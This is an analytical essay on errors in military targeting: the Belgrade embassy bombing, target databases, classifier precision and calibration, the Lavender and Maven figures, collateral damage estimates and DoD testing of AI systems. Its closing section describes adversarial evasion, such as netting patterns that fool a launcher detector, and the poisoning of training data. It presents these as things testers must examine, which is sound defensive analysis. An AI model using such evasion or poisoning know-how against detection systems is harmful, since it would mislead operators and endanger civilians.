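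Headquarters staff often want something simpler than a two-part code, such as a colored symbol on a map. A display might convert each rating into points, with five for A or 1 and one for E or 5, and color the symbol by the average. Reports rated A5, C3 and E1 would all average three points and appear in the same amber, though they call for different responses. The A5 report comes from a source with an excellent record who contradicts what everyone believed, so the staff should send a drone to look. The C3 report is ordinary and needs corroboration. The E1 report comes from a known fabricator repeating something that other sources confirm, so the staff can drop the fabricator and rely on the others.

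F and 6 don't belong on such a scale because they mean that reliability or credibility can't be judged. If the programmer puts them at the bottom, a new informant ranks below a proven liar. Weighting the two ratings equally also doesn't match how people read the code. *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024) cites experiments in which intelligence officers treated credibility as more important than reliability, contrary to NATO doctrine.

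The symbol also omits the date. Showing three colors instead of 36 possible ratings may be acceptable on a crowded map if a click opens the original ratings, the date of the observation and the report itself. If the display stores only the color, nobody can recover the other information.

### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

On May 7, 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five 2,000-pound satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in New Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring 20 embassy staff. Its crew had orders to hit the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, which bought equipment for the Yugoslav military.

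Three American officials gave detailed public accounts of the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Under Secretary of State Thomas Pickering presented the findings to the Chinese government in June (*Pickering on Embassy Bombing*, 1999). CIA director George Tenet (*DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*, 1999) and Deputy Secretary of Defense John Hamre (*Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999*, 1999) testified to Congress in July.

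China rejected the explanation, and state television ran a 15-minute rebuttal, according to The Independent. The encyclopedia article *United States bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade* reports that in October 1999 two newspapers, The Observer and Politiken, concluded that the attack was deliberate. The technical account that follows comes from the government that dropped the bombs, though it contains many admissions that embarrassed the agencies involved.

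#### How the officer located the building

The Los Angeles Times' *CIA's One Choice of Target in War Led to Embassy Blast* (1999) reported that the directorate's headquarters was the only target the CIA nominated in the campaign. The agency had the right street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but the bombs needed coordinates, and none of the three maps the staff consulted, from 1989, 1996 and 1997, showed the directorate.

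An intelligence officer estimated the position instead. Using the 1997 map, the officer marked two hotels and the Socialist Party headquarters, whose addresses were known, about a mile east of Bulevar Umetnosti. The officer drew parallel lines from these buildings to Bulevar Umetnosti and assumed that house numbers ran the same way along both streets. The numbering differed, so the estimate landed on the embassy, about 300 meters from the intended target. Soldiers learn this technique to find an approximate position in the field. Tenet said nobody should use it for aerial targeting.

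Three days after the bombing, a reporter asked whether the targeting had relied on a single source. According to the US Department of Defense's *Transcript* (1999), a senior intelligence official said it had not, because multiple sources had given the street address. Those sources did support the address, but the coordinates came from one officer's estimate. A target folder can thus contain well-corroborated facts and still depend on a single guess that connects them.

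#### Why several databases agreed on an error

The embassy had moved in 1996, but every database that listed it still placed it at the old address, about four miles away. Pickering explained that the staff had not built the target and no-strike databases independently, so the old address spread from one to another. When analysts searched for embassies near the target, every database wrongly showed none, and because the databases had a common origin, their agreement was not independent confirmation.

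To check the target's coordinates, reviewers at US European Command compared the figures on the target data sheet with those a mapping-agency analyst had entered in the database. Both Pickering and Tenet called this process circular. Satellite images didn't help either, because the reviewers expected an office building and the images showed one, without flags or seals.

The embassy's correct address was in the phone book and on the diplomatic list, and American officials had visited the embassy there. A 1997 intelligence report also contained the address, but the report was about something else and nobody entered the address in a database. When a reporter asked who was responsible for reporting embassy moves, the official at the Pentagon briefing answered, "Anybody." According to Tenet, the databases existed to catalog targets, not places to avoid, and managers often cut their upkeep first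 when money was short. So the embassy's record was out of date, and because the databases covered protected places poorly, anyone was unlikely to notice.

#### What the reviewers could not see

Reviewers at three CIA meetings considered the nomination without discussing how the officer had located the building. The package that went forward contained no warning about the method, and later reviewers assumed the location was accurate. Hamre testified that senior officers would have questioned the location if the folder had described the method. Nobody can test that claim, but without the description they had little reason to question it.

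One intelligence officer did have doubts. He had come across the nomination by chance and remembered information that placed the headquarters a block away. On May 4 he called an officer in Naples responsible for the target, and that evening he found more evidence for his view. He left for training before passing it on. When he returned on May 7, he learned that the building was on that night's list. He reached another officer in Naples, but the bomber was already on its way, and people there understood him to mean that the building was still a legitimate directorate target.

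Hamre said that the system had worked for 99.9 percent of targets, or about one error in 900. That figure counts only known errors, and a mistaken strike on most other buildings would be discovered more slowly than one on an embassy. Hamre also listed 30 cases of unintended damage. In three of them, not counting the embassy, people had identified the wrong target. In 14, investigators did not yet know whether the cause was human or mechanical.

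#### What the agencies changed

The Defense Intelligence Agency and the mapping agency set up procedures for making critical database updates quickly. Government agencies would have to report whenever a foreign embassy opened or moved, and in future conflicts the United States would ask other governments where their facilities were. New maps of Belgrade marked diplomatic sites and other protected places. The CIA also dismissed one officer.

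In July 1999, Hamre suggested as a possible remedy that target folders describe how analysts found the location, with higher standards for an office in a city than for an oil refinery. ICD 203 now applies a similar principle to analytic products, though it does not prescribe how to locate a building. Most of the announced changes were about embassies, whose governments can report a move, while a village clinic has no comparable channel to the Pentagon.

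### MIDB and its planned successor

Tenet told Congress that accurate databases mattered more than accurate maps. The Defense Intelligence Agency's Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB) holds information on foreign forces and infrastructure. *Defense Intelligence* (2020), a Government Accountability Office review, describes hundreds of intelligence, planning and operations systems that connect to MIDB, including targeting tools. If an MIDB entry is wrong, the error can appear on many screens, and a user who compares two of them may mistake the match for confirmation.

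According to GAO, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB) was more than 20 years old, and people had to update its records largely by hand. It lacked the capacity for all the information that forces needed, left out areas such as cyberspace, and could not use machine learning. In 2018, the Defense Intelligence Agency began work on a replacement, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), which would take in data automatically, track forces as they move, and add publicly available information. The agency released the first of five planned modules, on infrastructure, in May 2020.

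GAO also reported a risk in how MARS would keep its records up to date. Only certain organizations could change MIDB records in a given subject area, but the agency wanted to let anyone in defense intelligence add or update records in MARS. It was unclear how the agency would check these changes in time. More contributors could make the database more current, because the person who notices a new clinic could enter it directly, but they could also enter more mistakes. GAO added that the technology for automation was immature, and that it might be difficult to test MARS's algorithms in a way that analysts could understand.

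GAO recommended only that the agency better plan how to involve the future users of MARS, and ODNI agreed. GAO did not measure how many MIDB records were wrong, so its review can be used to judge the system's design but not to estimate its error rate. GAO also reported that the agency planned only limited software enhancements for MIDB during the transition, so any delay to MARS would leave forces depending for longer on a system that was receiving little improvement.

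Public sources conflict on the status of MARS and MIDB in 2026. Defense Daily's *DIA's New Military Intelligence Platform Nearing Full Operational Capability* quotes the head of the MARS program as expecting it to be fully operational in early 2026, after which the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) would retire MIDB. The Decoder, writing after the US strike on Iran in late February, describes MIDB as still in use and the transition as years behind schedule. The DIA did not directly address the delay when Bloomberg asked. The Decoder's account is secondhand, but it is later than the forecast and describes what happened, so MIDB probably remained the main target database well into 2026.

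The Decoder also reports that at least two intelligence databases have never been linked to the target database, and that an analyst's 2019 note about the site in Minab stayed in an unconnected tool. Some targeting experts hope that software will compare target records with public services such as Google Maps and flag differences for people to examine. Such a check might have caught the Belgrade error, since the embassy's address was public, but it would help less with a clinic that no public map shows.

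### Questions for the commander

A commander has no time to audit a database but can ask the staff about the few records a strike depends on. The questions below apply to typed entries, classifier labels and generated summaries.

| Question | Answer that should stop the process |
|---|---|
| Who or what observed this use of the building? | "It's in the database," with no observation behind it |
| When did someone last confirm it? | Only the date of the last edit, or a date too old for this kind of place |
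| How did the staff get from the source to these coordinates? | Nobody knows, or by a method too imprecise for the weapon |
| Do the records that agree come from separate observations? | They are copies, and nobody has checked the original |
| Which protected places could be missing from the lists we searched? | "The search found nothing," from staff who don't know what the lists leave out |
| Which image or record did the software use? | Nobody can retrieve it |
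| Has anyone who knows the place raised a doubt? | Yes, and nobody has resolved it |

Stopping here means holding the strike until someone finds a better answer, which may take one phone call. A commander with time for only one question about a fixed building should ask whether the staff have a dated observation that connects the claimed use with the building at these coordinates. The Belgrade staff had good evidence that the directorate was at Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but no evidence that it occupied the building they had marked.

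Live video can supply that observation within seconds for a moving launcher. It is less useful for identifying a clinic beside the road, because the roof seldom shows who is inside. Staff therefore have to locate such places in advance.

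## What accuracy figures, scores and confidence levels mean

A classifier will misidentify some people and buildings even when an image is recent and its origin is on record. Developers and officials often reduce its performance to one number, such as "90 percent accurate". Depending on how they calculated that number, the share of people on a target list who belong there could be nine in ten or fewer than two in ten.

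### Five measures from four counts

A classifier that divides people into combatants and others produces four counts. True positives (TP) are combatants it flags, and false positives (FP) are other people it flags. False negatives (FN) are combatants it misses, and true negatives (TN) are other people it does not flag.

| Measure | Meaning | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of combatants among everyone examined | (TP + FN) / all |
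| Accuracy | Share of everyone labeled correctly | (TP + TN) / all |
| Precision | Share of flagged people who are combatants | TP / (TP + FP) |
| Recall | Share of combatants who are flagged | TP / (TP + FN) |
| False-positive rate | Share of non-combatants who are flagged | FP / (FP + TN) |

Targeteers also use "precision" to mean how close a bomb lands to its aim point, so a precise bomb can still hit a man whom a classifier wrongly flagged.

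Accuracy is a poor measure of how well a program finds something rare. If 2 percent of a town's people are combatants, a program that never flags anyone is 98 percent accurate but finds no combatants.

### Why most flags can be wrong

In a hypothetical town of 100,000 people, 2,000 are combatants, and a classifier correctly classifies 90 percent of the combatants and 90 percent of everyone else.

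| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combatants | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Others | 9,800 | 88,200 | 98,000 |
| Total | 11,600 | 88,400 | 100,000 |

Accuracy and recall are both 90 percent, but precision is only 15.5 percent, because just 1,800 of the 11,600 people flagged are combatants. The other 9,800 are only a tenth of the non-combatants, but they outnumber the correctly flagged combatants because the population contains far more non-combatants than combatants.

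If developers cut the false-positive rate from 10 percent to 1 percent, the classifier flags 980 non-combatants instead of 9,800. The list shrinks to 2,780 people and precision rises to 65 percent, so about one in three people on the list is still a non-combatant. To reach 90 percent precision with the same recall, the classifier could wrongly flag only 200 of the 98,000 non-combatants, a false-positive rate of about 0.2 percent.

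The calculation is quicker with odds. Before any flag, the odds that a person in this town is a combatant are 1 to 49. A flag multiplies those odds by recall divided by the false-positive rate. Here that is 90 / 10 = 9, so the odds become 9 to 49, a probability of 15.5 percent. With the lower false-positive rate, the multiplier is 90 and the odds become 90 to 49.

If half the people examined are combatants, the starting odds are 1 to 1, and the same flag raises them to 9 to 1, or a 90 percent chance that the person is a combatant. A vendor who tests the original classifier on 1,000 combatants and 1,000 civilians will therefore get 90 percent for accuracy, precision and recall. Even if the vendor reports these figures honestly, the buyer can still end up with a list that is mostly wrong if combatants are much rarer among the people it screens.

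### Lavender and the reported 10 percent error rate

The best-known error rate in military targeting comes from Gaza. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation based on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, describes software that rates almost every resident from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be a militant. The software looks for features shared by known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. A book by the commander of Israel's signals intelligence unit describes a similar machine and gives examples of these features, such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months. Officers chose the rating at which someone became a target, and the list of targets held 37,000 names at its peak.

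According to these sources, about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people the software had selected. They found it 90 percent accurate in identifying affiliation with Hamas. The army then approved sweeping use of the software, with only a brief human review of each junior target.

The 90 percent is a precision, whatever the sources called it, because the staff sampled people the software had already selected. The invented town's 15.5 percent does not apply to Lavender. Gaza had about 2.3 million residents, so a false-positive rate of 10 percent would have put more than 200,000 people on the list, several times the reported peak. If precision was 90 percent for 37,000 names, about 3,700 people were on the list wrongly, or less than 0.2 percent of the residents who did not belong on it.

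The figure of 3,700 depends on several things that nobody outside the military knows, including what the staff counted as correct. Hamas governed Gaza, so its affiliates included police officers and civil defense workers as well as fighters. +972 Magazine takes the 10 percent to be people outside the military wing, but the sample it describes tested affiliation with Hamas, which is a broader category. One source who worked with the data science team said the training data included civil defense workers labeled "Hamas operative". If the people checking the sample used the same definition, they would have counted a flagged civil defense worker as a correct identification.

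The accounts also do not give the minimum rating for inclusion in the sample. A senior officer said that on days without enough targets, the army attacked at a lower threshold, which brought in more police and civil defense staff. Suppose a strict threshold yields 20,000 names, 90 percent of them correct, and a looser one adds 10,000 names, 60 percent of them correct. Precision for the whole list falls to 80 percent. The sample also could not show how many militants the software missed, because it included only people the software had selected. Sampling error is a smaller problem than any of these, at a few percentage points for a sample of several hundred people.

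A correct name also does not guarantee a correct strike. The same officer said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger. Suppose 90 percent of the names are right, 95 percent of the phones are still with their owners, and 90 percent of the owners are still at home when the bomb falls. If these chances are independent, a strike hits the intended militant about 77 percent of the time. +972 Magazine reports a case in which officers located a target at home at 8 p.m. and the air force bombed the house at 3 a.m. By then he and his family had moved, and two other families with children were in the building.

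#### The Israeli military's denials

The Israeli military disputes much of this account. In a statement published in full in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it denies using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It describes Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It says analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition.

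Some later evidence fits the military's description. In a New York Times investigation, *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), 16 soldiers and officials described databases, including Lavender, that listed suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses. But three officers said some units treated a listing in Lavender as enough to confirm someone as a militant. The military denied that this was its policy and said superiors would have overruled an analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

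The claim that no system predicts who is a terrorist is harder to accept. In a February 2023 presentation described by Human Rights Watch (2024), the head of AI and data science in the signals intelligence unit spoke of a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" and said it was first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was Lavender or something built on the same technology. The presentation is the officer's own account, but it contains no evidence for the 90 percent figure, which depends on anonymous sources. Ynetnews also reports 90 percent but attributes it to intelligence sources in the same investigation, so its report adds no support. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defense think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the systems.

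### What the Maven figures measured

The published percentages for Project Maven concern object recognition, the machine-learning software that marks people, vehicles and buildings in images. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* distinguishes this software from the Maven Smart System, so the software's error rate does not apply to the whole platform.

Project Maven first sent an algorithm to the Middle East in December 2017, to analyze video from ScanEagle drones. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites a Defense One report that the algorithm was about 80 percent accurate a week into combat trials. The landscape already differed from the training footage, and Jack Shanahan, the general then in charge, told reporters that scrub, animals and sparser buildings made it important to refine the algorithm in the first five days, according to UAS Vision.

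Larger changes in scenery reduced accuracy more. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, reports that the models' success rate fell from 70 percent in Afghanistan to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. In Ukraine, the algorithms struggled with snow and tanks that had lost their turrets.

The best-known comparison of Maven with human analysts comes from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to Military Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. The overall figure depends on the share of test images taken in such conditions. If a fifth of them were, and Maven scored 30 percent on those, it must have scored 67.5 percent on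 the clear images to average 60. With equal numbers of poor and clear images, it would average about 49 percent.

None of these reports defines "accuracy" or "success". The usual formula for accuracy requires a count of true negatives, but when a program searches a photograph for trucks, every patch of empty ground could count as a true negative. The testers must have measured something else, perhaps recall. A program that finds six of ten trucks has a recall of 60 percent, but if it also marks 14 sheds as trucks, its precision is only 30 percent. Anyone who uses the comparison with analysts also needs to know whether the analysts saw the same images as the program and how long they had.

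These figures describe models that developers have had years to replace, so they are not a reliable guide to error rates in 2026. Current figures are hard to find, partly because forces use the Maven Smart System in operations. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition*, a history of how the Army and its contractors developed the system, withholds details of it for that reason. Brigadier General John Cogbill, deputy commander of the XVIII Airborne Corps, gave the platform a "C", according to AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps’ 'Tricky' AI Journey*. The grade may be a fair verdict from a user, but it can't be converted into a number of wrong labels.

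### When a score is a probability

Many classifiers attach a score between 0 and 1 to each label. The scores are calibrated if they match how often the labels are correct, so that nine in ten labels with a score of 0.9 are correct. In symbols, P(correct | score = s) = s. To check this, testers group labels with similar scores and count the correct ones in each group.

Military Times reports that in 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting program was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions, although its confidence score was 90 percent. In 200 labels with that score, a user would have expected 20 errors but found about 150. Major General Daniel Simpson, who disclosed the result, attributed it to training on the wrong data.

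A change in the base rate can ruin calibration even if the objects look the same. Suppose developers test a launcher detector on images of which half show a launcher, and find that labels scored 0.9 are right 90 percent of the time. In service, only one image in fifty shows a launcher. The odds that a label with that score is right fall from 9:1 to 9:49, so it is right only 15.5 percent of the time. Staff who know both base rates can correct the score by multiplying its odds by the new base-rate odds and dividing by the old ones. They often don't know the new base rate, because they bought the detector to find out how many launchers there are.

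Lavender's reported ratings are hard to interpret as probabilities. Human Rights Watch thinks that the tool uses positive-unlabeled learning, which trains a model on confirmed members of a group and a large pool of people whose status nobody has confirmed. That pool includes members whom analysts have not yet found, so the developers have no set of confirmed civilians against which to count false positives. If analysts had labeled a random half of all members, a simple model that learns to separate labeled from unlabeled people would estimate half the true probability of membership, and a rating of 45 would mean a 90 percent chance. In practice, known members are seldom a random sample, because some are easier to find than others, and the right correction is then unknown. None of the officers who spoke to +972 Magazine described a check of whether nine in ten people rated 90 were militants.

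Calibrated scores can still be useless. A program that gives everyone in the invented town a 2 percent chance of being a combatant is perfectly calibrated, but it cannot help anyone decide whom to investigate. Scores can also be right on average but badly wrong for one group, such as police officers whose phone contacts resemble those of fighters.

An uncalibrated score can mislead staff who compare it with the threshold for acting on an output, H / (H + B), where H is the harm and B is the benefit. If the harm is four times the benefit, the threshold is 80 percent. A raw score of 0.9 would appear to clear it even if the true probability were only 15.5 percent.

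### Likelihood and confidence in intelligence reports

Software developers often call a model's score its "confidence". Intelligence analysts use the word for something else. Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), separates the likelihood of an event or development from the analyst's confidence in the basis for that judgment. To express likelihood, analysts must choose from one of two sets of terms:

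| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Confidence depends on the logic and evidence behind the judgment, including the quantity and quality of the sources and how well the analyst understands the topic. To avoid confusion, ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. Its directive does not define high, moderate or low confidence, so two offices can use the same word for different amounts of evidence.

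An analyst might judge it very likely (80 to 95 percent) that a warehouse holds missile parts, but with low confidence because the judgment depends on one informant. Another might give the same likelihood with high confidence after a week of drone video and intercepted calls. One new report could overturn the first judgment, so a commander who can wait has more to gain from another drone flight in the first case. High confidence can also go with an even chance. A team that has watched a truck switch unpredictably between two depots for a month has good evidence that tonight's odds are about even.

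The probability bands are wide for strike decisions. "Likely" can mean that 45 in 100 judgments are wrong, and "very likely" may mean a probability above or below a 90 percent threshold. Even if well-calibrated analysts called 1,000 targets "almost certain", they would be wrong about 10 to 50 of them.

A classifier's score can be read as a likelihood only if testers have shown that it is calibrated on similar cases. A score of 0.9 would then mean "very likely". Even a calibrated score is not a measure of confidence in ODNI's sense, because the same pixels produce the same score whether the image is from yesterday or from 2016. The analyst has to judge the age of the image, the relevance of the tests and the other sources separately. If the screen shows "confidence: 90%", an officer trained on the directive may think the sourcing is strong.

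### Percentages and "reasonable certainty"

Legal and operational standards for identifying a target are written in words rather than percentages. American rules of engagement, for example, have required "reasonable certainty" that a proposed target is a legitimate military target. That judgment concerns one target and is based on the information available about it. A precision of 90 percent describes a whole list, and means that a tenth of the names on it are wrong without identifying which ones.

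By contrast, one officer told +972 Magazine that an officer who did not know for sure that the machine was right could still know that "statistically it's fine". That view is defensible because a measured error rate may be a better guide than an officer's unmeasured conviction. A senior officer said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

That argument is weak because a list-wide rate gives no reason to stop looking. The 90 percent might combine people identified as members through intercepted orders with people who once owned a militant's phone. If listening to one more call would separate them, the average does not excuse skipping it, because the duty to verify applies to each attack. Human Rights Watch adds that the laws of war presume civilian status, whereas relying on a suspicion score means presuming that people with certain associations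 may be attacked. By the same reasoning, a 10 percent error rate does not prove that any particular strike was unlawful, since that depends on what the officers knew about that person and what else they could feasibly have checked.

### How a collateral damage estimate works and fails

Even if the target is correctly identified, an attack may be unlawful because it would harm too many civilians. The collateral damage estimate used to judge this doesn't require AI. In a simple version, staff multiply the number of people expected at each place within the weapon's reach by each person's chance of being killed there, and add up the results. A blast model can calculate that chance from physical inputs such as the weapon, the distance and the building's structure, but staff must estimate how many people will be there when the bomb falls. If twice as many people are inside as they assumed, the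 estimate is half what it should be, even if the blast model is accurate.

Kingsley describes how Israeli officers routinely estimated that number in Gaza when they lacked better data. The military divided the territory into 620 sectors, counted working phones in each from cell tower signals, and compared phone and Wi-Fi use with prewar levels to estimate what share of residents remained. Officers then assumed that people in a given building had left at the same rate as the neighborhood:

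people in the building = prewar residents × share of the neighborhood remaining

A house with ten prewar residents counted as having five if half the people had left the area. Some inputs may have come from machine-learning software, since NZ Herald cites two people who said that image recognition on drone footage was also used for the civilian counts.

Every term in the formula can be wrong. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found population figures for 620 blocks in the source code of an Israeli military website. The figures matched a ten-year-old census, though Human Rights Watch could not confirm how the military used them. Phones also went silent when power or the network failed, which made occupied areas look empty. Suppose a building had 24 residents before the war and phone use in its sector has fallen to a quarter. The formula gives six people. If half the phones still in the sector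 have no power, a better estimate is 12, and if 14 relatives have also moved in for shelter, it is 26. At the start of the war, officers could approve most strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk. The formula's estimate of six is well within that limit, but 26 exceeds it.

An estimate can also give the correct total for a neighborhood while being wrong about every house in it. Suppose ten houses had ten residents each, and five of the families left. The formula gives five people per house and a correct total of 50, but each house holds either ten people or none. A strike on a militant at home hits one of the occupied houses, so it endangers ten people, twice as many as estimated.

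The count also goes out of date. Eight officers told the Times that hours often passed between the assessment and the strike. In mid-November 2023 the air force attacked a money changer linked to Islamic Jihad seven hours after officers had last checked where he was and who was with him. He had left, and the strike killed two women.

There is very little evidence on how these estimates compare with actual deaths. According to 11 officers, the military rarely tried to count the civilians killed, even in its reviews after strikes, which made it almost impossible to assess the model. +972 Magazine's sources said that for junior targets the army dropped the usual post-strike check, so officers did not know whether the target had died. From November, officers from the American Joint Special Operations Command warned their Israeli counterparts that the model was producing catastrophically imprecise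 assessments. Israeli Air Force analysts also urged colleagues to use more drone surveillance. Both groups were professionals with access, but no error rate was published with either warning.

The Israeli military did not answer the Times's questions about the model but said that its methods follow the law. It told The Guardian that commanders assess proportionality on the information available before a strike, not on the outcome. That is a sound way to judge a commander's decision, but staff can correct a biased forecast only by counting the deaths after strikes.

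## What testing a system shows and what it leaves open

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out how US testers should examine machine-learning systems before and after forces start using them. It covers operational testing, which checks whether a system works for its users in realistic conditions, and live-fire testing, which assesses how well it survives attack and how lethal it is. Unlike Directive 3000.09, the manual is not limited to weapons. It defines an AI-enabled system as any software, application or tool that operates even partly with AI, so the manual can cover a target-ranking program that the department acquires.

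### Four datasets and who may see them

Suppose a contractor is building software to label missile launchers in drone images. Under the manual, the contractor and the testers use four sets of images:

| Dataset | Purpose | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers fit the model to these examples | Developers and testers |
| Validation | Developers check how well the model is learning and adjust its settings | Developers and testers |
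| Test | Developers and testers measure what the finished model can and cannot do | Developers and testers |
| Independent test | Testers measure how the model performs in operational conditions | Testers, not developers |

A validation dataset comes from the same population of images as the training data, so a good score on it shows only that the model performs well on other images from that population. The test dataset may come from that population too. Despite its name, a validation dataset is unrelated to system validation or target validation.

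The program manager must give testers access to the training data and the trained model, while the testers withhold the independent test set from the developers. The program manager and the test organizations appoint a "trusted agent" to help build and maintain the test data.

Keeping the test secret matters because developers who can retake it will eventually pass. A detector that mislabels 1 percent of images has about a 5 percent chance (0.99^300) of labeling 300 images correctly. If a developer tries 20 such versions on the same 300 images, on average about one will pass by luck.

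The independent set must contain no example from the other three. It must represent the operation, draw on existing planning scenarios, and mix familiar examples with new kinds of examples and faulty inputs. The images may be real or synthetic, and test plans must identify which are synthetic. Two nearly identical frames that a drone films one second apart count as different examples, so the wording would allow one in the training set and the other in the independent set. The Department of Defense suggests measuring how similar the test and training data are, which would reveal this overlap.

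### The model, the system and its operators

Tests of the model by itself are optional under the manual, which lists what they "may" include. For example, testers can check how the model behaves under attack or whether training it twice on the same data produces two different models.

Testers must run the model inside the complete system, on the planned hardware or in a realistic simulation, with the other components and the people who will use it. They must also consider how compressing a model to fit a smaller computer affects it. A launcher detector that does well on a server may miss more launchers after engineers compress it for a drone. Many systems contain several models, and the test strategy has to cover each one and their combined results.

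Testers have to assess whether operators can predict and interpret what the system does, including outside the conditions it was built for. They also examine whether operators notice unexpected behavior in time to prevent harm to the mission, and whether the instructions are good enough. For example, testers can give drone crews a recorded mission with a few wrong labels and count how many the crews catch.

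The manual requires testers to evaluate the possible consequences of errors, deficiencies and vulnerabilities, but sets no scale of severity and no maximum. Its description of system safety mentions harm to users, equipment and other systems, but not to civilians. A test team could therefore report that a false launcher label wastes a missile without considering the people in the building it hit. A fuller evaluation would trace each type of error through to a strike and estimate how many people would die.

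The manual also sets no minimum for accuracy, precision or recall. The pass mark comes from each program's requirements, so a commander who hears that a detector passed operational testing still has to ask what error rate the testers accepted.

### Why testers cannot check every case

Engineers also test systems during development. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains why comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. It does not extend this argument to software that follows human-written rules, such as a formula for blast damage, because standard testing methods still apply there.

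It gives five reasons. Model outputs are inherently unpredictable in practice. A small change in the input, such as a shadow across a truck, can change the label. Some models are so complex that nobody can follow how they reach a result. Models also have a huge number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, and a computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions. Finally, outputs depend on the training data in complicated ways, so adding pictures of snow could change how the model labels pictures of the desert. Developers also change these systems quickly, so last month's results may not hold for this month's version.

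If ten conditions, such as light, season and altitude, affect the launcher detector and each has five settings, there are 5^10, or about 9.8 million, combinations. Testing each combination once, at one test per second, would take 113 days.

Testers can run fewer tests if they assume that most failures involve only two conditions acting together. A few dozen well-chosen tests can then cover every pair of settings. But those tests could miss a failure that occurs only when snow, dusk and a camouflage net coincide.

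The Department of Defense also recommends formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a program has a certain property. Engineers might prove that the software around the detector never forwards a target whose coordinates match an entry on the no-strike list. The proof would cover every possible input, but it could not show that the list includes the clinic.

### What a clean test record supports

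Since testers can only sample, they have to infer the error rate from a limited number of trials. Let p be the true error rate and n the number of trials. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no errors at all is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Therefore, 300 trials without an error support the claim "below 1 percent", and 3,000 support "below 0.1 percent". The 95 percent means that the true rate lies below the bound in at least 95 of 100 such tests. It does not mean that this particular detector has a 95 percent chance of being good enough.

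Even one error raises the number of trials considerably:

| Errors found | Upper bound | Trials for "below 1%" | Trials for "below 0.1%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / n | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 / n | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 6.3 / n | 630 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7.8 / n | 775 | 7,750 |

Testers should fix the number of trials in advance. If they keep adding trials and stop as soon as the result looks good enough, the bound no longer holds.

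Even a system with a low error rate is likely to make errors if it is used many times. At an error rate of 1 percent, 1,000 uses produce ten errors on average and usually between 4 and 17. The chance of no errors is about 1 in 23,000. Even at 0.1 percent, the chance of at least one error in 1,000 uses is 63 percent. War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, a 2026 commentary, reports that intelligence officials want to use Maven to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. At that pace, a 1 percent error rate would mean ten errors an hour on average.

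The trials also have to match the claim. If 150 of the 300 images show launchers and 150 show harmless trucks, a test with no errors supports only the claim that the rates of missed launchers and false labels are each below 2 percent. If only 15 of the images were taken at night, the upper bound on the error rate for night use is about 18 percent. If the stakes require staff to be 99 percent sure of a launcher label before acting, testing alone can support that only if about 300 launcher labels in a row are correct, on images in which launchers are as rare as they will be in the operation.

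Testers can easily overstate how independent their trials are. Suppose the 300 images are ten frames from each of 30 flights. Frames from one flight share the same weather, camera and terrain, so a detector that gets one right will probably get the next one right. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of frames per flight and r is the correlation between results from the same flight. With m = 10 and r = 0.5, the 300 images are equivalent to about 55 independent trials, and the upper bound rises from 1 percent to about 5.5 percent.

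### When the operating conditions change

Test results support conclusions only about the version and conditions that the testers sampled. Suppose a detector mislabels 1 percent of images in the desert, where developers tested it, but half of all images in snow. More desert trials would not reveal the error rate in snow, and if a tenth of the detector's flights move to snowy mountains, its overall error rate rises to 5.9 percent.

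Enemy deception is harder to deal with because the enemy chooses the cases. Suppose the detector fails on trucks under one pattern of netting, which appears in 1 of every 1,000 randomly chosen test images and so adds 0.1 percentage points to the measured error rate. An enemy who discovers the weakness can put the netting on every launcher, or on school buses if the pattern makes harmless vehicles look like launchers. Live-fire tests under the manual must therefore include evasion, in which someone designs inputs to fool the model, and data poisoning, in which someone tampers with the data used to train or test it. Even if the system withstands known tricks, its error rate against untried ones remains unknown.

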